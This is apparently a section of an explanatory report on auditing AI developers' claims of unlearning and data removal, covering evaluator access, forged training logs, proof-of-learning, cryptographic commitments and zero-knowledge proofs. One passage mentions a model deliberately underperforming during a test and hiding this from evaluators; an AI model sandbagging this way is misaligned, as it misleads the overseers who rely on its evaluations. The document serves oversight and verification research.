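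If unlearning worked perfectly, every run would produce the kind of model that comes from training on the retained data alone, and the auditor would guess right about half the time. If the auditor reliably does better, they can calculate a lower bound on ε, the number that limits how well any test can tell the two kinds of model apart. The auditor chooses the false-alarm rate in advance. The main version of the test sets δ, the extra allowance in the definition, to zero.

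On small images and Shakespeare's text, two methods with mathematical guarantees had very small lower bounds on ε. Methods without a guarantee, including gradient ascent and further training on retained data, often had lower bounds above 50 or 60. Even ε = 8 puts almost no limit on what a test can detect, so bounds this high rule out any useful guarantee.

An auditor who finds a large bound can reject a claim of indistinguishability with a known error rate, which few other audits allow. A small bound doesn't prove the claim, since a cleverer auditor might guess better. The audit is also too expensive for a frontier model, because every run requires training another copy and applying the unlearning method to it.

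### What evaluators get in practice

Outside evaluators usually have far less access than these tests need. Brundage and colleagues reviewed practice up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. A few got early or privileged access, mostly limited to prompts. According to Charnock and colleagues, nobody had yet tried white-box access for outside evaluators on a closed model. However, OpenAI had allowed more than prompts in 2023, when it let outsiders fine-tune models and see token probabilities.

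Auditors also have little time. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. That is enough time to run thousands of prompts, but not a thorough relearning test. The fine-tuning attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models took 17 hours on two chips, so trying 40 settings one after another would take about four weeks.

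Some evaluators have since had better access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, began a pilot in February 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored the models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this access unprecedented. METR was looking for signs that AI agents might act against their developers' wishes, not for removed knowledge, but raw reasoning would help with removal claims too. A capable model might underperform on purpose during a test, which would be hard to detect from its answers alone. Its raw reasoning can show whether it worked out the right answer to a virology question before giving a wrong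 one.

Developers have reason to be cautious, because token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design and an evaluator who fine-tunes a model learns how to get around its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting evaluators work through a controlled interface. They think frontier companies could offer fine-tuning and token probabilities now. This access would let auditors refute many more removal claims, although few developers could also supply a never-trained model of the same size.

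Once a developer publishes a model's weights, auditors can get them without anyone's permission. But a test meant to inform the release decision has to happen before then, under an agreement with the developer.

### Is it the same model?

The model an evaluator tests may not be the one people use. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer may change a model considerably during a 20-day evaluation, and Brundage and colleagues note that companies often update their systems afterwards without inviting evaluators back. This matters especially for unlearning, because an unrelated update can restore what the model had lost. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions their findings depend on, and that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions change.

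With an open-weight model, the auditor can publish a digital fingerprint of the file it tested, and anyone can check their downloaded copy against it. With a hosted model, outsiders can use the service but can't check the file. The auditor could instead save the token probabilities for a few hundred prompts during the test and send the same prompts to the public service every week. A large difference would show that something had changed, though it might be only a new filter or system prompt. Matching results would be reassuring but couldn't rule out a change that affects only other prompts.

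## Can an auditor confirm what the model was trained on?

Some removal claims describe how the developer made the model, such as "we retrained it without Karin's pages" or "we filtered virology out of the pretraining data". Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that nobody can settle such a claim from the finished weights, because the developer could have got the same weights by training on different data.

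### Two datasets, one model

Models usually train on a batch of examples at a time. For each example, the training program computes a gradient, which measures how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. It then averages the gradients across the batch and adjusts the weights by a small multiple of the average.

Take a model with a single weight w, and let its error on a record with value x be (w − x)²/2. The gradient is w − x. For a batch with the records 2 and 8, the average gradient is

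[(w − 2) + (w − 8)] ÷ 2 = w − 5.

A batch with the records 4 and 6 has the same average. If w starts at 0 and each step subtracts a tenth of the gradient, either batch moves it to 0.5, then 0.95, and eventually close to 5, so the final weight is consistent with both datasets.

Suppose the person behind record 8 asks for its deletion. If unlearning only requires weights that training without the record could have produced, the developer can leave the model unchanged and show that training on records 4 and 6 instead could have given the same weights. The same model would then count as having both learned and unlearned record 8. Thudi and colleagues call substituting records in this way forging.

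A training log can be forged too. The log lists checkpoints and the batches used between them, and an auditor reruns each step to see whether it leads to the next checkpoint. A developer that trained on the record has the genuine log, so it only needs to replace the batches that contain the record. The replacement batches don't have to lead to exactly the same checkpoint, because rounding varies between computers and the auditor has to allow for small differences.

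Larger batches make forging easier. If the update from a single example has variance σ², the chance that the average over b examples differs from the overall mean by ε or more is at most σ²/(bε²). With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 10% for a batch of 1,000 and 0.1% for a batch of 100,000. Most large batches therefore produce nearly the same update, so many could be swapped for one another.

Thudi and colleagues forged a training log for a small network that reads handwritten digits. They sampled batches that left out a chosen image and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With 1,000 images per batch, the resulting weights were a distance of about 10⁻⁶ from the true ones. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a developer could use forged logs to deny that a record was in its training data.

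Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure. A developer can claim to have run a particular algorithm, and an auditor has to check that the developer ran it.

The argument is about what is possible, not what is likely. If a model recites a patient's forum post word for word, the obvious explanation is that it trained on a copy, even if some strange collection of other texts could have produced the same weights. The argument is a stronger objection to a claim that the model never trained on the post, because a developer can't prove that from the weights. It is a weaker objection to indistinguishability as defined earlier, which compares the models a procedure tends to produce and not just the models it could produce.

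### How hard is it to forge a batch?

In the example with one weight, a batch of one record has the gradient w − x, which identifies the record exactly. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for fully connected networks that train on one example at a time. For larger batches, they prove that exact forgeries can exist, but usable ones are hard to find. For example, a forged image might need pixel values outside the permitted range of 0 to 255. Similarly, if every record in the one-weight example had to be a 2 or an 8, no other pair could replace the original.

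Suliman and colleagues also measured how much error an auditor must tolerate. They reran honest training steps on models of up to 5.7 million parameters and compared the rounding errors with the errors from known forging attacks. When the attacker had to replace a whole batch, the forging errors were at least 10,000 times as large as the rounding errors in two common number formats. But in a less precise format, bfloat16, replacing one example in 100 sometimes gave an error about as large as an honest one. This is worrying because developers often train large models in bfloat16, and a deletion request may affect only one example in a batch.

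*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) takes a stricter approach that allows no error. It gives conditions under which a training step is provably unforgeable, and an auditor can check them quickly on a real checkpoint. Every checkpoint sampled in the study met the conditions, including some that the earlier method had classed as forgeable. Baluta, who presented the work, suggests that courts could use the test in disputes over training data.

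Suliman and colleagues object that the proof covers only existing kinds of attack, which look for replacements in the original dataset. They got zero error when they reran steps on the same hardware with settings that fix the order of operations. On a different chip, though, rerunning steps from a genuine log gave errors of up to about 10⁻⁶, so an auditor without the developer's hardware would have to reject honest developers or tolerate some error.

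Forgers may also have to use odd-looking data. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, study the set of data points whose gradients come within ε of a target. Under certain assumptions, the set's size shrinks in proportion to ε^((d − r)/2), where d is the number of values in a data point and r depends on the model's gradients. If d − r is 20, reducing ε tenfold makes the set ten billion times smaller. Ordinary data would then almost never work, and a statistical test might expose the artificial examples a forger needs. But the result doesn't rule out a clever search that finds plausible examples.

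These replies make a forged log much easier to catch. But every check requires a log and someone to rerun steps from it, so an auditor still can't prove anything from the weights alone. Suliman and colleagues add that proving exactly what a model trained on requires rerunning every step, which may be impossible for a large model trained on text from the web. Thudi and colleagues' practical conclusion therefore still holds, although auditing the procedure looks more promising than it did in 2021.

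### Logs that an auditor can replay

A scheme called proof-of-learning has the developer save checkpoints so that an auditor can rerun parts of the training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found ways to cheat it. In one, the developer makes each weight change so small that every step falls within the auditor's tolerance, whatever data the developer uses. They conclude that nobody can build a provably robust version until researchers better understand how deep networks train.

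The developer can also cheat before the log begins by training on private data and presenting the result as its starting weights, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out. The method in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) prevents this by requiring the developer to commit to a random seed before training. The seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the data, so the developer can't choose which examples share a batch either.

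They add a quick test based on a short-lived form of memorisation. For a text d and a checkpoint W,

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on d,

where loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. Memorisation peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, then fades. If the log lists a document at one point but the peak is missing, the developer may not have used it there. An auditor could also run the supposedly missing virology papers through all the checkpoints and look for a peak that the log doesn't explain.

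Choi and colleagues tested their methods on language models including a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The methods can add as little as 1.3% to the original training compute, but the auditor has to see the data and the weights. They acknowledge that any efficient check will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points. Their approach therefore suits a claim about a whole subject better than one about Karin's 40 pages.

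The arithmetic of spot checks shows why. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, let the verifier choose stretches of training at random after the developer has committed to its checkpoints. If a share s of the stretches is fabricated and the verifier reruns k of them, the chance of catching at least one is at least

1 − (1 − s)^k.

If a tenth of the run is fake, 30 reruns give a 96% chance of hitting a forged part. But if a run has a million steps and the developer forges only the 40 that used Karin's pages, the verifier would have to rerun about 75,000 single steps for a 95% chance of hitting one. Even then, the verifier would miss a forgery that fell within the tolerance.

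Nguyen and colleagues tested SciCheck only on networks of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly because the verifier trains a reference model. So an auditor checking a single deletion might as well retrain the model.

In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) sort existing checks on unlearning into two types and show how a dishonest developer can pass both while keeping the information. One method replaces each deleted example with the most similar remaining example of the same class. Suliman and colleagues found that this method left errors about as large as those from Thudi and colleagues' attack, so a careful rerun would often catch it, but an auditor who uses a loose tolerance or never reruns the steps doesn't have that protection.

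### Committing to the data

A developer can make a log harder to rewrite by publishing a cryptographic commitment to its dataset before training. The commitment is a short code computed from the data. It reveals nothing about the documents, but it will no longer match if the developer later changes them.

A common way to commit to a dataset is to build a Merkle tree. The developer computes a code (a hash) for each document, combines the hashes in pairs to make new ones, and repeats this until one is left. To show later that a document was in a set of a billion, the developer has to reveal only about 30 other hashes. Building the tree adds little to the cost of training a model of any size.

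The commitment fixes the list of documents, but it doesn't show that the developer trained on those documents, or only on those. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a fuller record, with commitments to the weights, the optimizer's state and the data at every training step. A developer that received a deletion request after training couldn't rewrite this record without detection.

A developer could still plan ahead by training a model in secret, finding replacement batches for the sensitive records, and then running the official training on the replacements. Thudi and colleagues warn that even a perfectly verified computation could use forged data in this way, so an auditor also needs rules about where the data came from. Such planning would be much harder if the developer had to commit to the dataset before a public random draw decided the order of training.

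### Proving the training without showing the data

Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove a statement about secret information without revealing the information. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, which applies them to training. The developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. An auditor can then ask for the result of any agreed calculation on the dataset and weights.

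These proofs take an enormous amount of computing. The table gives times published in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang).

| What the proof covers | Size of model | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| One training step of an image classifier (Kaizen) | 10 million parameters | About 15 minutes |
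| One fine-tuning step (VeriLoRA) | 13 billion | About 250 seconds |
| A finished model's score on chosen text (zkLLMPoT) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the operations measured |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take nearly three years. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) note that the work of proving a whole training process grows in proportion to the number of steps. VeriLoRA handles a bigger model because the fine-tuning it proves changes only a small set of added weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls this the natural place to start, since the rest of the model stays fixed.

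In zkLLMPoT, the developer commits to the model's weights, the auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. Although the name stands for zero-knowledge proof of training, this doesn't prove what the model was trained on. An auditor could use it to check whether a closed model predicts Karin's forum posts suspiciously well, but a normal score wouldn't show that her posts were never in the training data.

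Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues (June 2026) think a proof of an entire frontier training run is feasible if the auditor checks random parts of it. The developer would commit to its data, starting weights and architecture before training, and to selected intermediate calculations during it. An auditor's device would record traffic between the machines. When challenged, the developer would rerun a step and prove that the result matched both its commitments and the recorded traffic.

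They put the extra cost at 2–10% of training for a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters. Most of this comes from making the chips perform every operation in a fixed order, which also removes rounding errors that could conceal a forgery. Keeping the weights from the last 100 steps would take 81 terabytes. These are estimates for a system nobody has built, and they think a proof of concept is about three years away. The design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, both common at the frontier.

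*zkUnlearner* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to unlearning itself, with defences against two known forging attacks. The value of such a proof depends on the procedure it covers. A developer could prove that it ran gradient ascent correctly, and much of the knowledge might still be recoverable. Proof that it retrained from random weights without the forget set would be much stronger evidence of removal.

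### Trusting the chip

Another option is to run the training on trusted hardware, a chip that signs a record of which program it ran on which data. The chip performs the ordinary calculations, so this avoids most of the computation that a zero-knowledge proof adds. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) mentions an earlier scheme of this kind for proving unlearning in hosted services.

The auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and believe that nobody has tampered with the chip. That is a lot to assume when the developer keeps the machine in its own building. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from servers with Intel and AMD chips. Someone with such a key can sign a statement about a computation that never happened.

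Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that only a few companies make suitable chips, which is a problem for an agreement between rival countries. They expect chips designed for verification to take six to ten years, and they know of no technical way to verify a frontier training run today.

### Showing that a dataset is clean

A claim about filtering needs evidence that the developer trained only on the committed dataset and that the dataset contains no hazardous text. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data. A proof system can run an agreed classifier over every document, but it won't detect hazardous text that the classifier misses.

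Suppose a dataset has 500 million documents, of which 100,000 contain hazardous virology. The developer's classifier catches 95% of them, and the developer deletes everything it flags. The developer can then prove that the classifier finds nothing in the remaining data, although 5,000 hazardous documents are still there. If the classifier caught only 20%, the developer could prove the same thing with 80,000 still there. The developer therefore has to name the classifier in the claim and give its miss rate, measured on documents that experts have labelled.

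The developer shouldn't see those documents in advance. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) chose training data so that a model scored over 99% on an audit set known in advance and less than 30% on new examples of the same kind. Every cryptographic proof was valid, because the model did get that score on the audit set. Six of the nine published schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable. They recommend using fresh audit data that is independent of the model and its training data. For a filtering claim, the auditor could likewise choose a second classifier after the developer commits to the dataset.

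Experts can also read a random sample, but hazardous documents are too rare for this to provide strong evidence. As with prompts, finding none in a sample of 3,000 only limits the rate to about 0.1%. The dataset could still contain 500,000 hazardous documents, five times as many as before filtering. Sampling only documents that contain virology terms gives a lower limit for that group. If 8% of the dataset contains such terms, roughly the share that O'Brien and colleagues' keyword search flagged, finding no hazardous documents in a sample of 3,000 limits their number in that group to about 40,000.

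Keeping the dataset secret makes the check very slow. Liang and colleagues' fastest timing was 41 seconds for 512 tokens, on a model with just over a billion parameters. At that speed, a classifier of the same size would take about 1,400 years on one machine to cover the 550 billion tokens O'Brien and colleagues used. A much smaller classifier would be faster, but the practical choice for now is probably to let a trusted auditor read the data.

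Absence is easier to prove for one exact document, because the developer can show that the document's hash isn't in the committed set. But changing a single comma changes the hash, so this check would miss a lightly edited copy of Karin's forum post.

### Keeping the evidence and deleting the data

An auditor can't replay a training run without the training data, including any records that people have since asked the developer to delete. If the developer retrains the model without Karin's pages, it can delete the old log and keep the new one, which doesn't contain her pages. If the developer instead makes the existing model unlearn them, an auditor who wants to check the whole process needs her pages and the checkpoints from before the unlearning.

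Those checkpoints may still contain her diagnosis. *Forget Unlearning*, presented at ICML in 2023, shows that unlearning methods which save partial calculations can leak deleted records over a series of model releases. Even retraining may not protect a record if people decide what to delete after seeing earlier models, because which records remain can then reveal something about the deleted ones.

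A developer can reduce the conflict by adding a secret random number to each document before hashing it. When Karin asks for erasure, the developer destroys her pages and their random numbers but keeps the hashes. Nobody can then test a guess about her pages against a hash, and the commitment still works for every other document. But nobody can rerun the steps that used her pages.

The GDPR's exceptions to erasure cover legal obligations as well as legal claims. A law that required training records could therefore justify keeping some of Karin's data for a limited time, but a developer that only wanted evidence for a future audit would have a weaker case. It would be better to finish the audit soon after training and then delete any data that is no longer needed, although later auditors would have to rely on the first auditor's findings. SciCheck already does something similar with checkpoints,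 keeping only the ones drawn for checking.

A developer can usually keep a secure copy of published virology papers for auditors. Auditing is harder when a copyright settlement requires a company to destroy books it used for training. Once the files are gone, nobody can replay the training runs that used them, so the parties should agree on any audit before the destruction date.
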